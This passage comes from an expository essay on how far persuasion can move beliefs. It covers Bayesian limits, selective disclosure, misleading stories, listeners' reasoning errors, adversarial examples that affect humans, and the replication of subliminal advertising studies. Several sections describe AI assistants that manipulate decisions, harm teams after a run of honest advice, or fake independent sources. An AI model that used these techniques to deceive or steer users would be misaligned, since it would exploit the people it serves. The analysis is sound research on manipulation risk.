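When both sides are added up over all these items, the left side becomes the chance of meeting such strong evidence when the claim is false. The right side is at most 1/*k*, because its probabilities add up to at most 1 before the division. Moving the listener from 1% to 50% takes a ratio of 99, so this happens at most 1 time in 99 when the claim is false. Moving her from 1% to 99% takes a ratio of 99 × 99 = 9,801, so this happens at most 1 time in 9,801 when the claim is false.

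The same limit holds if a persuader keeps running tests and stops as soon as the combined ratio reaches *k*. The whole run of results up to that point is itself one piece of evidence with a ratio of at least *k*, so the chance of ever reaching *k* is at most 1/*k*.

Having many listeners helps a deceiver. In an old fraud, a man writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to those who got the correct prediction, and splits them again. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row, a result 1,024 times as likely if the man is always right as if he is guessing. He has misled 1 person in 1,024, which is exactly the limit, and with a million addresses he would mislead nearly a thousand. A careful recipient who initially put the chance that he was infallible at one in a million would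 still put it at only about 0.1%.

### True claims with plenty of evidence

For a true claim, there may be almost no ceiling below certainty. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and a listener gives this a 1% chance and otherwise thinks the coin is fair. Each head multiplies her odds that the coin is biased by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. With three heads to every tail, about 70 tosses raise her probability of bias to 99%, and about 106 raise it to 99.99%. Tosses would never change her mind only if she had started with a probability of exactly zero.

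The evidence that exists or that someone could collect therefore sets the ceiling for an honest arguer. A more intelligent persuader might find more evidence or design better experiments. But if little evidence survives, as with the private motives of someone long dead, a listener's belief in a claim may stay near their prior even if the claim is true.

People who disagree can both expect more evidence to help their side. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves that, roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects a more informative experiment to move the other's belief closer, on average, to their own prior. Someone who is sure that the coin is biased expects 70 tosses to win the doubter over, while the doubter expects to stay at 1% on average. A persuader's sincere confidence that the evidence will convince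 everyone therefore comes from the persuader's prior, and doesn't show that the listener's limit is wrong.

### Hidden evidence

Now suppose the listener doesn't know how the persuader chooses what to show. He tosses a fair coin 20 times, gets 10 heads and 10 tails, and shows her only the heads, which she takes for the whole record. She calculates a likelihood ratio of 1.5^10, or about 58, for "75% heads" over "fair", and raises the probability she gives to "75% heads" from 1% to about 37%. The full record has a ratio of 1.5^10 × 0.5^10, or about 0.056, which would have lowered that probability to about 0.06%.

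Every toss he shows is real, and her arithmetic is correct for the record she thinks she has. But the 1/*k* limit no longer applies. Under that limit, a fair coin would produce a ratio of 58 at most 1.7% of the time, but a persuader with 20 tosses to choose from can show ten or more heads about 59% of the time. With 40 tosses he would typically have 20 heads to show, and she would end at 97%. So there is no ceiling on how far selection can move a naive listener, provided the persuader can collect enough data.

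A listener who knows that he made 20 tosses can protect herself by assuming that the ten she hasn't seen were tails. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that this kind of suspicion can force full disclosure, through a process economists call unravelling. In his model a salesman can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, every salesman with a better product would prove it. Silence would then mean below-average quality, so the best of the remaining salesmen would speak up too, and so on until only those with the worst products had nothing to gain by speaking.

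Milgrom's proof uses the average-posterior result. No salesman accepts a lower estimate of his product than full disclosure would give him, so the buyer's estimates are never too low. On average they must equal the true quality, so they can't be too high either.

Unravelling requires the buyer to notice that something is missing. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the persuader made 20 tosses and a 90% chance that he made only 10, and she knows he would hide any tails. The ten heads then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 instead of 58, and raise her belief that the coin is biased from 1% to less than 3%. If she thinks 10 and 20 tosses equally likely, the ratio is about 0.37 and the ten heads are evidence against bias. A fair coin gives ten heads in ten tosses only once in 1,024 tries, but exactly ten heads in twenty tosses about 18% of the time. So if the coin is fair,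 hidden tails are a more likely explanation than luck, even when she thinks there is only a 10% chance that he made 20 tosses.

The listener's uncertainty protects her on average, but the persuader can also exploit it. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails when the listener doesn't know how much evidence the persuader has and the persuader can't prove a lack of it. For example, a fund manager can hide some bad years by pretending to have a shorter trading record. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Gao (2022) finds that when datasets are large, persuaders with plenty of data and a poor case gain by dropping observations until the rest looks like the complete record of somebody with a better case. Honest people with a good case and little data lose, because they show everything and are still suspected. As the listener becomes surer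 how much data there is, the result approaches full disclosure.

Limited attention also prevents full disclosure, even when the listener knows how much evidence exists. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer isn't fooled on average but learns less. Unravelling can also fail if the listener has only a few actions to choose from, because a slightly better impression may not change what she does. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives conditions under which a persuader who can only disclose or withhold evidence does as well as one who can commit to a test in advance. Even then, this persuader doesn't exceed the limit of the prior divided by the threshold.

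A listener can allow for forgery in much the same way. If she thinks that someone with a false claim would forge a convincing trial report 5% of the time, the report's ratio can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however impressive it looks, so it can raise her belief from 1% to at most 17%. Further reports from the same source add nothing if someone willing to forge one would forge them all. If she instead puts the chance of forgery at 0.1%, the cap rises to 1,000 and the report can raise her belief to 91%. This is why honestly earned trust is so useful to a deceptive adviser.

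### New stories for known facts

So far, we have assumed that the listener knows how probable the evidence is under each claim. Often she has the facts but needs someone to explain what they mean. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a persuader who adds no facts but offers a new account of how the known facts came about. The listener adopts this account if, given her prior, it makes those facts more probable than her existing account does.

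In their example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor starts out thinking that all success rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely and that the same rate applies to all five companies. Under this account, which is true, the next company has a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, and the predicted chance rises to 80%. The five results have a probability of 1.7% under the true account and 8.3% under the entrepreneur's. The investor adopts the false story because it fits the results about five times better. If the investor were willing to consider any story, the prediction could reach 99%.

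There is a limit here too. Let *D* be the probability of the known facts under the listener's existing account. A new story has to make the facts at least as probable as *D*. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for a claim is its prior, times the probability of the facts if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the facts. The probability in the middle can't exceed 1, and the divisor is at least *D*, so:

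posterior ≤ prior / *D*

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with a broker who wants a customer to invest in a fund. The customer thinks that 20% of such funds are good, and he will invest if he believes this one has at least a 50% chance of being good. The fund did well last year. Under his existing explanation, that result had a probability of 35%, and it raises his estimate that the fund is good to 43%. The broker can offer an explanation that raises his estimate as high as 20/35, or 57%, so he invests. She can't convince him that the result proves the fund is good, because a strong year would then have a probability of at most 20%, and her explanation would fit the result worse than his own. If he thought only 10% of funds were good, the strong year would have had a probability of 30% under his existing explanation, and no other explanation could raise his estimate above 33%.

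By the same formula, a listener at 1% can reach 50% only if the known facts had a probability of 2% or less under her existing account. This condition is easily met when there are many facts. For example, any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million. A story in which the coin was bound to land in exactly that order fits a million times better. Prior divided by *D* is then far above 100%, so the formula doesn't limit how far she can move.

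The statistician Richard Royall made a similar point with a pack of cards, in an example quoted in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). Drawing the ace of diamonds is 52 times more probable if every card in the pack is an ace of diamonds than if the pack is normal, and a hypothesis of the same kind would fit any other card. A Bayesian who thought of all 52 trick packs beforehand would divide her suspicion among them. If she gives them 1% in total, split equally, the draw multiplies the probability of one by 52 and rules out the other 51, so the total is still 1%.

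The listener in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model has no prior over stories, doesn't make up stories herself, and doesn't allow for the persuader having seen the facts first. A broker can therefore prepare one story for a good year and another for a bad one, and raise her belief that a fund is good in either case. This would be impossible if the average-posterior result applied to her. She keeps her prior about how common good funds are, which still limits how far the broker can move her. If he could change that prior too, and she accepted the change, he could move her any distance.

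More information can make this listener easier to mislead. A politician's long record, for example, contains many events that supporters and opponents can each explain in their own way. Facts with only one reading constrain a persuader. Nobody can argue, for instance, that a 29-year-old is eligible to be president of the United States. A truthful opponent may not protect the listener, because a true account of a random process often fits what actually happened badly. Competition between persuaders favours stories that make everything that happened seem expected. Such stories give her no reason to change her mind, so she ends up near her prior belief, whether or not it was right.

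These results depend on the assumption that people choose the story that fits best. Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite psychological research to support it, and find that their main results still hold if the listener holds biased experts to a stricter standard or averages over the stories she hears. They don't measure how far such stories move real people.

Finding a good story may be much harder than recognising one. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats choosing what information to present and choosing how to frame public information as the same mathematical problem. If a persuader can include or leave out each of 20 features of a case, there are more than a million possible framings. Without any new facts, a persuader that searches faster than humans do could find stories that no human would have thought of.

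### Arguments that add no facts

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test detects every case, but it is also positive for 1 in 99 healthy people. Someone who knows all this may still think that a positive result makes the disease almost certain. But among 10,000 people, 100 sick and 100 healthy ones will test positive, so the correct probability is 50%. This argument can move her belief by nearly 50 points, even though she learns nothing new about the disease or the test.

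An argument that adds no new evidence would not move an ideal Bayesian listener, because she has already worked out everything that follows from her beliefs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and nobody has it. The rules of arithmetic are enough in principle to find the factors of a 200-digit number, but people who know the rules can't do it in their heads.

If a listener's basic beliefs are consistent, sound arguments from those beliefs can lead her only to conclusions they already imply. A better arguer may get her to those conclusions sooner but can't get her to any others. An argument also guarantees less as uncertain premises are added. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its chance of being false is at most the sum of the premises' chances of being false. If two premises are each 95% likely, the conclusion is at least 90%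 likely, but with ten such premises the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%.

Real people's beliefs are often inconsistent. A woman might assign 95% probability to each of two premises and 1% to the conclusion that follows from them. An argument can show her that she has to change something, but logic doesn't determine what. A persuader can lead her from the premises to the conclusion, or from her disbelief in the conclusion to doubt about a premise. Which belief she gives up depends on how firmly she holds each and on what the persuader draws her attention to. Probability theory sets no ceiling on how far a persuader can move her in this way.

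A listener who can't properly check an argument has to judge it by how likely she would be to hear one this convincing if the claim were false. Suppose an ordinary speaker can find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A convincing argument from this speaker has a likelihood ratio of 8, which should raise her confidence in a claim from 1% to about 7%. If a brilliant speaker can find one for all true claims and 90% of false ones, the ratio is only 1.1, and her confidence should hardly change. When the listener knows how skilled the persuader is, greater skill can therefore lower the ceiling on how far she should be moved. This doesn't apply to a proof she can check step by step, because she no longer has to rely on how convincing it seems.

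### Which assumptions real listeners meet

The ceiling on false claims depends mainly on whether the listener knows how the persuader selected the evidence, the story or the argument. If she doesn't, correct arithmetic won't keep her from being misled, as the example of 40 tosses of a fair coin shows. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how well people allow for selection in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. A sender saw a hidden number and several clues to it, then chose which clues to show a receiver, who tried to guess the number. The sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible. The sender could show at most one clue in some cases and at most three in others, and had either exactly that many clues to choose from, 10 or 50. Both participants knew how many clues the sender had.

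Most senders showed their best clues, roughly as the theory predicts, but a minority held back misleadingly good ones when the hidden number was low. Receivers partly understood the problem, since they became more sceptical when the sender had more clues to choose from, but their guesses were still too high on average in every version. They guessed fairly well when the sender had neither selected nor withheld clues, and made larger mistakes when the sender had done either. Farina and colleagues found that selection distorted the guesses more overall than concealment, because senders selected clues far more often than they concealed them.

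People in this experiment therefore only partly met the assumption, even under favourable conditions. Newspaper readers aren't told how many stories the editor rejected, and someone talking to a chatbot can't see the arguments it discarded. Listeners may also be unable to tell whether a clue is real, which other experiments study directly. No listener meets the assumption of logical omniscience, but that also lets people learn from good arguments.

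Institutions can supply some of the missing knowledge. In the United States, prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling any patients. Registering a hypothesis in advance also stops researchers from fitting an explanation to results they have already seen. The woman whose brother shows her one alarming trial of her heart medicine could find all ten trials in the registry and ask him about the other nine.

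## Whether exploiting cognitive flaws has a limit: theory and automated search

The Bayesian limit of prior divided by threshold applies to a listener who handles probabilities correctly. Real people make mistakes, and economists have worked out how several kinds of mistake affect the limit. Some raise it, which gives a persuader more room, some lower it, and one common mistake removes it.

### Listeners who don't follow Bayes' rule

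de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, give Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor a judge who reasons badly. For a large class of errors, they can still calculate the best he can do. In this class, the listener's prior and the belief a correct reasoner would reach together fix what she ends up believing. If the correct answer is 60%, for example, she might always arrive at 45%, whatever message led there. As long as her belief rises with the correct one, the persuader can find the correct belief that corresponds to her threshold for acting. The ceiling is then her prior divided by that number.

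For the listener who starts at 1% and acts at 50%, the Bayesian ceiling is 2%. If she always moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior, she reaches 50% only when the correct posterior is 99%, so the ceiling falls to about 1%. If she were slightly more stubborn, even conclusive proof wouldn't get her to 50%.

Suppose instead that she gives too little weight to how rare true claims of this kind are, an error called base-rate neglect. Economists often describe it with a formula by David Grether that raises the prior odds to a power below 1. With a power of one half, this becomes:

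posterior odds = √(prior odds) × likelihood ratio

Her prior odds are 1 to 99, and their square root is about 1 to 10, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 is enough to make her act, where a correct reasoner would need 99. A test that is positive for every true claim and for one in ten false ones makes her act about 11% of the time, and ten in eleven of those decisions are wrong.

The 11% applies to a single message. By the same formula, a message with no information (a ratio of 1) moves her from 1% to 9%. If she repeats the error with each message, a second empty one takes her to 24%, and ten take her almost to 50%, where the weakest evidence will push her past it. So a persuader who can send many messages may have a ceiling near 100%. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies how a persuader's gains from a biased listener change over time.

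Bad reasoning can sometimes benefit the listener. In one of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, a customer is unreasonably biased against a product, so the firm can persuade her only if it limits its recommendations to cases where the product suits her very well. Up to a point, this bias leads her to better purchases than a rational customer would make. They also prove that, for most pairs of errors in their class, neither error makes a listener easier to persuade in every situation. The same holds when most of these errors are compared with Bayes' rule.

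One error outside this class, which economists call correlation neglect, has no ceiling. A listener who makes it follows Bayes' rule but treats copies of the same report as independent evidence. A report that is twice as likely if the claim is true should raise her belief in the claim from 1% to 2%. If she reads it in seven places, she doubles her odds seven times and reaches 56%. A persuader whose report appears for every true claim and half of the false ones can get her to act about half the time. With an almost worthless report, only 1.01 times as likely if the claim is true, he would need 462 copies, but she would act 99% of the time.

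In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin prove the stronger result that a persuader with enough sources can make a listener who treats correlated sources as independent believe almost anything, even the opposite of the truth almost every time. In their example, a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the persuader wants the listener to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong answer. The persuader succeeds a third of the time with one source, half the time with three and two-thirds of the time with ten, and the success rate approaches 100% as more sources are added.

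Suppose there are ten sources, each right 60% of the time, and the listener knows this. The persuader arranges for all ten to be right together in a third of cases, and for four to be right and six wrong in the rest. When the listener sees six sources against four, she sides with the majority and becomes 69% sure of the falsehood. Checking any single source wouldn't help her, since each one really is right 60% of the time. But if she knew about the arrangement, she could work out the truth in every case.

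Levy and colleagues call this a worst case, because the listener suspects no connection between the sources and the persuader can use any number of them. Few people would take 462 identical reports for independent ones, but several experiments they cite found that people do mistake connected sources for independent ones. The politician whose AI adviser wrote both the think-tank report and the constituents' letters would be making the same mistake.

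People can also learn from having been misled. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies listeners who don't know the persuader's strategy but learn from experience over many rounds. Some look back at all the times they made a particular choice and ask whether a different one would have served them better. In the long run, a persuader gains no more from them on average than from a perfect reasoner. Others do whatever has worked best on average so far, and a persuader who changes strategy over time can sometimes do much better against them. For instance, after a long run of honest advice, the average result of following it still looks good for a while after the persuader starts lying. Both kinds of learner need to find out how their choices turned out, and someone who has voted or refused a treatment may never find out.

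### Adversarial examples

These results all start from a known error, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about taking over a mind concerned flaws that nobody has found. Computer vision shows that a system can work well and still have such flaws. A neural network that correctly recognises an elephant may label it a clock after a program has changed the pixels slightly. The program calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the answer worse, and repeats. Researchers call the resulting image an adversarial example. People who look at it still see an elephant, perhaps with some noise. If human minds had a similar weakness for words, a short, odd sentence might influence people in ways that no argument could.

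Nobody can run this calculation on a brain. But an image that fools several networks often fools another that the attacker has never had access to, so it might also fool a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with images designed to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. They flashed the images at 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. Some images showed neither of the two possible answers, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". For these images, people picked the targeted answer significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

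The altered images also caused mistakes when the right answer was available. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. The alterations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same alterations turned upside down. The attacks worked far better on machines. In Elsayed and colleagues' tests, they succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against networks that had not been used to design them. People with unlimited time generally saw what was really in the picture.

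Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether any effect remained when people had unlimited time. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, they showed two altered versions of the same picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People's choices matched the networks' classifications 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in one experiment, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The alterations changed each pixel by at most 2 to 16 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Neither answer contradicted what the picture showed, so the experiments found that people were slightly sensitive to the alterations, not that they made mistakes. In a separate untimed test with pictures of cats and dogs, errors rose from 8.9% to 13.5%, though the alterations may just have hidden useful details.

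Forced choices can also exaggerate how closely people's answers match a network's. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives the example of an orange curve that a network labels a volcano with high confidence. People who must choose between "volcano" and something quite unlike it may pick "volcano" without seeing one. The experimenters therefore offered a lighter, a missile and a table lamp alongside "volcano", because these objects share the curve's superficial features.

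### Algorithms that steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for weaknesses in how people choose. They trained a neural network to predict how people play a simple game, then trained a second algorithm against it for hundreds of thousands of steps, because training against real people would have taken far too long. Once the algorithm had learned to steer the network, it played against new people.

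In the first game, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The algorithm tried to steer them towards one target square. It had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, but it could decide when. It put rewards behind the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

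This game is weaker evidence of a cognitive flaw than it seems. Players saw only the rewards behind the squares they chose, and among those, the target did give better rewards. The algorithm selected their evidence, like the man who shows only the heads from his coin tosses, so a perfect reasoner who expected a fair game could also have preferred the target.

The second game tested attention. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The algorithm chose only the order of the shapes. The 139 players averaged 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

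In the third game, people could invest up to 20 units in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the algorithm decided how much to return. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to maximise its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. Against 209 players, it earned significantly more than random repayments did. The same search can also serve good ends, since a version trained to equalise earnings narrowed the gap between the two sides.

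More recent studies involve similar tasks or come closer to ordinary advice:

- In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, 3,521 people played the two-option game against competing algorithms. One of these rewarded the target choice in a regular pattern and suspended the pattern whenever a player strayed.
- In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant helped 25 human teams honestly for 10 rounds and then tried to harm them for 15. The teams scored lower than their first rounds predicted, especially when the attacker had learned from data and not from a psychological model.
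- Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people who made financial and emotional decisions with an AI's help. An AI with a simple manipulative goal could sway them as well as one that also used established psychological strategies.
- *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an attack that leaves an AI's wrong prediction alone and changes only how the AI explains it, so that users go on trusting it.

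We can learn little about conversation from these simple games. Someone choosing between two squares has no prior opinion, risks a few cents and has no reason to suspect an opponent. The algorithm controls everything the player learns and sees the result of each move within seconds. In a conversation, people have their own beliefs and can ask questions, consult others or leave, but a speaker can also vary far more than the timing of smiley faces. The 70% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower estimate of what a speaker could achieve in conversation.

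### Knowing the target

A persuader may know too little about the person to find a weakness. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* shows how much a wrong model of the person can reduce a persuader's influence. In simulations of the two-option game, a schedule designed for the right model of the player produced the target choice 64% of the time. A schedule designed for a different model produced it 53% of the time, less than the 55% achieved with a person's rough intuition about rewards.

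But the model doesn't have to describe the individual. Dezfouli and colleagues trained theirs on 484 people and tested the algorithm on others, and it did only about 6 points worse than in simulated play. In theory, too, small errors reduce success only slightly. If the persuader fears that the listener who starts at 1% may end up with a belief as much as 5 points below the correct one, he can aim for 55% instead of 50%, which lowers his guaranteed success rate from 2% to 1.8%.

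People also differ in how much a given message persuades them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs after every message from a language model. Of 84 people, 44 hardly changed their beliefs, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly changed back. Such differences limit a persuader who has to say the same thing to everyone. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model of persuasion by new stories, a persuader does better when he can tell each listener a different story in private. A persuader who can choose his targets can also skip the people whose beliefs hardly change.

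An attacker could instead look for something that works on almost everybody. Elsayed and colleagues did this with neural networks, designing each image to fool ten of them. They noticed that images which fool many networks often start to look meaningful to people. For example, a cat altered to pass as a computer from several angles develops features that look like a computer's. This is only an analogy, but if language works the same way, a message that moved most people might look like an ordinary argument or appeal, which people could recognise and discuss.

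### A narrow channel and few chances to practise

Some sceptics think text is too narrow a channel for strong control, as in Caplan's ten-word example. But even ten words allow a vast number of messages, about 10^40 with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The two-option game has about 6 × 10^46 reward schedules, and an algorithm found effective ones among them. A stronger objection is that words are a poor means of controlling a brain in detail, because readers take in the meaning and ignore most of the rest. A writer also can't change a word by 1%, as an image attack can change a pixel. These limits are a good reason to doubt that a text could make someone move an arm against their will, but a much weaker reason to doubt persuasion through meaning, since "the building is on fire" can empty an office. A persuader may also have hours of conversation, a voice and pictures.

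Lack of feedback may be a more serious obstacle, because a person, unlike a copied network, remembers failed attempts. Large numbers of conversations would help, as Kokotajlo argues, but small improvements are hard to detect. To tell reliably whether a new version of a message works on 11% of people instead of 10%, a persuader needs about 15,000 conversations with each version. The 30 million practice chats in Barnes's estimate would allow about 1,000 such comparisons. With better statistical methods, a persuader could learn more from each chat, but one who wants a rare and extreme act may see almost no successes.

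An algorithm can practice on simulated people quickly and at little expense, but it may learn to exploit the simulation's faults instead of human ones. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary can push a model into situations its training data never covered, where it predicts people's behavior poorly. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models simulate listeners poorly. The models were persuaded even by a naive persuader, and scored about 65 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80 for real people. A simulated listener with an explicit network of beliefs scored 81, but the judge was a language model. Even a listener that seems human to a judge may not share people's undiscovered weaknesses, so a persuader would still have to test the results on people.

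### Resistance

People who feel pushed often push back, which psychologists call reactance. In Moore and colleagues' data, people were persuaded less when the messages relied more on a source's authority. The same pattern appeared in 750 debates from an earlier study, although a correlation can't show that reactance caused it. Resistance limits a persuader only if he can't hide the pressure or plan for the response. Players in the two-option game had no obvious pressure to resist. If someone reliably does the opposite of what she is told, a persuader can steer her as easily as someone who obeys, by telling her to do the opposite of what he wants.

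In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed a more general defence, which they called epistemic vigilance. People check what they are told, for example by considering whether it fits what they already know and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Sperber and colleagues argue that if listening had done people more harm than good, people would have evolved to stop listening, so they must have some way of filtering out bad information. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier adds that these checks made people more open to information, because they could safely accept more of it. On his view, disabling the checks makes people stubborn rather than gullible, which would rule out most stories about brainwashing.

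Critics doubt the filter is that good. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it and need effort to reject it afterwards, so a distracted person would be more gullible. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian pointed out that people are poor at detecting lies, and suggested that communication works mainly because most speakers are honest. If so, we can infer little from the evolutionary argument about a persuader who has no reason to be honest.

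The argument also concerns the average result of listening. Someone who gains 1 unit from each of 99 honest messages and loses 50 from one lie is still 49 units better off for having listened. Vigilance could therefore have evolved and still leave people open to rare but very harmful deceptions. Vigilance also developed in response to human speakers. A machine that is usually right, never contradicts itself and has no visible motive might pass every check, although people can learn new checks, such as asking who trained it.

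Psychologist Tom Stafford gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on vigilance. In *Language models are persuasive*, he points out that people who hear one side usually hear the other too, and that whatever first led them to a belief is likely to influence them again. The partial drift back in Moore and colleagues' data is consistent with this. But a persuader who talks to someone every day could keep renewing the effect, and one who needs only a single irreversible act doesn't need the effect to last.

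### What nobody has proved

Levy and colleagues prove that no limit exists for a listener with one exactly defined flaw. Nobody has proved anything comparable for real people, either for or against a limit. A limit must exist in a trivial sense, because there are finitely many texts of 500 words, and one of them would have the greatest chance of success with a given person at a given moment. That chance might be 2% or 99%, and even if it were 99%, a search might never find that text.

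Theory gives some reason to expect undiscovered weaknesses. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, has adversarial examples if it handles ordinary noise or variation imperfectly and its inputs are complex enough. People misread noisy images, so small changes that fool them may well exist. But the argument is about classifying inputs, and misclassifying an image is very different from giving up a firm resolution.

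The image experiments don't settle the question either. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons why people with enough time weren't fooled. The brain's many feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to different images, which nobody can find by attacking networks built so differently from a brain.

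## Replication studies of subliminal advertising, priming and ego depletion

If human minds have flaws that a persuader could easily exploit, psychologists and advertisers may already have found some. Since the 1950s they have reported that a brand name flashed too fast to see sells drinks, that a handful of words about old age makes people walk more slowly, and that a few minutes of self-control leaves people less able to resist a bad argument. These would all be manipulation, because none works by giving the person a reason. Other researchers have since repeated many of the experiments with more people and stricter methods, and most of the effects they tested shrank to almost nothing.

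### Subliminal advertising

A subliminal message is one that people see or hear too briefly or faintly to notice. In 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, claimed that he had flashed messages about popcorn and Coca-Cola at cinema audiences and that sales had risen. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* (Bustin, Jones and colleagues, 2015) recounts that he later admitted to making up the data. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* (Huestegge) reports that the claim still influenced legislation in several states. In a survey that Bustin and colleagues cite, 62% of American adults believed that subliminal messages were constantly bombarding them.

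*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) pooled 23 experimental results from nine articles. In these experiments, people chose between products, or said which they would buy, after exposure to a hidden brand name or image. The average effect was *d* = 0.0045 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.07), so the hidden messages made no detectable difference.

Later authors usually quote a more favourable figure from the same article, a correlation of *r* = 0.0585 (*d* of about 0.12). Trappey got this figure after removing two strongly negative outliers, which was bound to raise the average. Even then, by Trappey's conversion, a hidden message would raise the rate at which people choose a product only from 47% to 53%. The stated total of 3,565 participants also counts a sample of 425 four times and a sample of 106 ten times. If these are the same people each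 time, only about 1,300 took part.

Researchers then proposed that a subliminal message works only on people who already want something like the product. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues reported that flashing "Lipton Ice" made people more inclined to drink that brand, but only if they were thirsty, for instance after eating salty food. Even if it were real, this effect would be modest, since thirsty people would drink something anyway.

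Bustin and colleagues tried a similar experiment with 140 Americans at their own computers. Half of them saw "Red Bull" 30 times for about 33 milliseconds, each time followed by a row of Qs to mask it, and the other half saw the same letters scrambled. Those shown "Red Bull" then rated their chance of ordering one on a late night at 3.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.6 among those shown the scrambled letters, a *d* of about 0.4. The difference appeared only among people who scored high on sensation seeking. But the experimenters could not check how long each computer showed the words. They excluded seven people who reported seeing "Red Bull", and others may have glimpsed it without saying so.

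Huestegge also studied thirst, in two experiments. In the first, with 230 people, some of the results suggested that a hidden drink brand influenced later choices. In the second, with 146 people who were all made as thirsty as possible, the brand had no effect. The first result was therefore probably due to chance, although a study of 146 people would miss an effect size of 0.3 more than half the time.

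Hiding a message may be what stops it from working. When people see a neutral object with something pleasant, such as a brand of water beside a puppy, they tend to like the object more. A meta-analysis of 253 studies estimated this effect at *d* = 0.52. In *Contingency Awareness in Evaluative Conditioning*, Heycke (2018) flashed pictures or words too briefly for people to see, under several conditions that might have helped the effect appear. The experiments pointed to no effect when the material was invisible, and Heycke suspects that earlier successes came from material that people could see. A persuader who wants to build a pleasant association would do much better to show the material openly.

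### How publication bias inflates effects

Publication bias inflates published effects because null results are published less often. It can make a trick that does nothing look well established.

Suppose 1,000 teams test a useless trick, each with 30 people in the treatment group and 30 in the control group. With groups this small, luck alone typically moves the measured *d* up or down by about 0.26. By convention, a result is statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. Here, that means a *d* above about 0.52 or below about −0.52. About 25 of the 1,000 teams will get a significant result in the direction they hoped for. Their average *d* will be about 0.6, because only a large difference can be significant in a study this small. If editors accept all 25 of these studies and one in fifty of the others, readers will find about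 45 studies with an average *d* of 0.33.

A meta-analysis of these 45 studies would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Adding more studies that editors had selected in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If 20 other teams repeated the experiment with 200 people in each group and published every result, their average would probably lie within 0.05 of zero. The meta-analysis and the replications would then disagree, even though nobody had made an arithmetic error or faked any data.

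The number of unpublished studies need not be as high as 955 for every 45 in print, because researchers can also get significant results by choosing among outcomes and analyses after seeing the data. A team that measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports the best one has a 22% chance of a significant result in favor of a useless trick, so 1,000 such teams would have about 220 successes instead of 25. Preregistration limits this freedom, because researchers commit to their outcomes and analyses before they collect the data.

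Statisticians also try to correct for the missing results afterwards. One sign of missing results is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, which happens when small studies are published only if they find a large effect by chance. But every correction depends on a guess about which results are missing, and different guesses can give very different estimates.

### Behavioural priming

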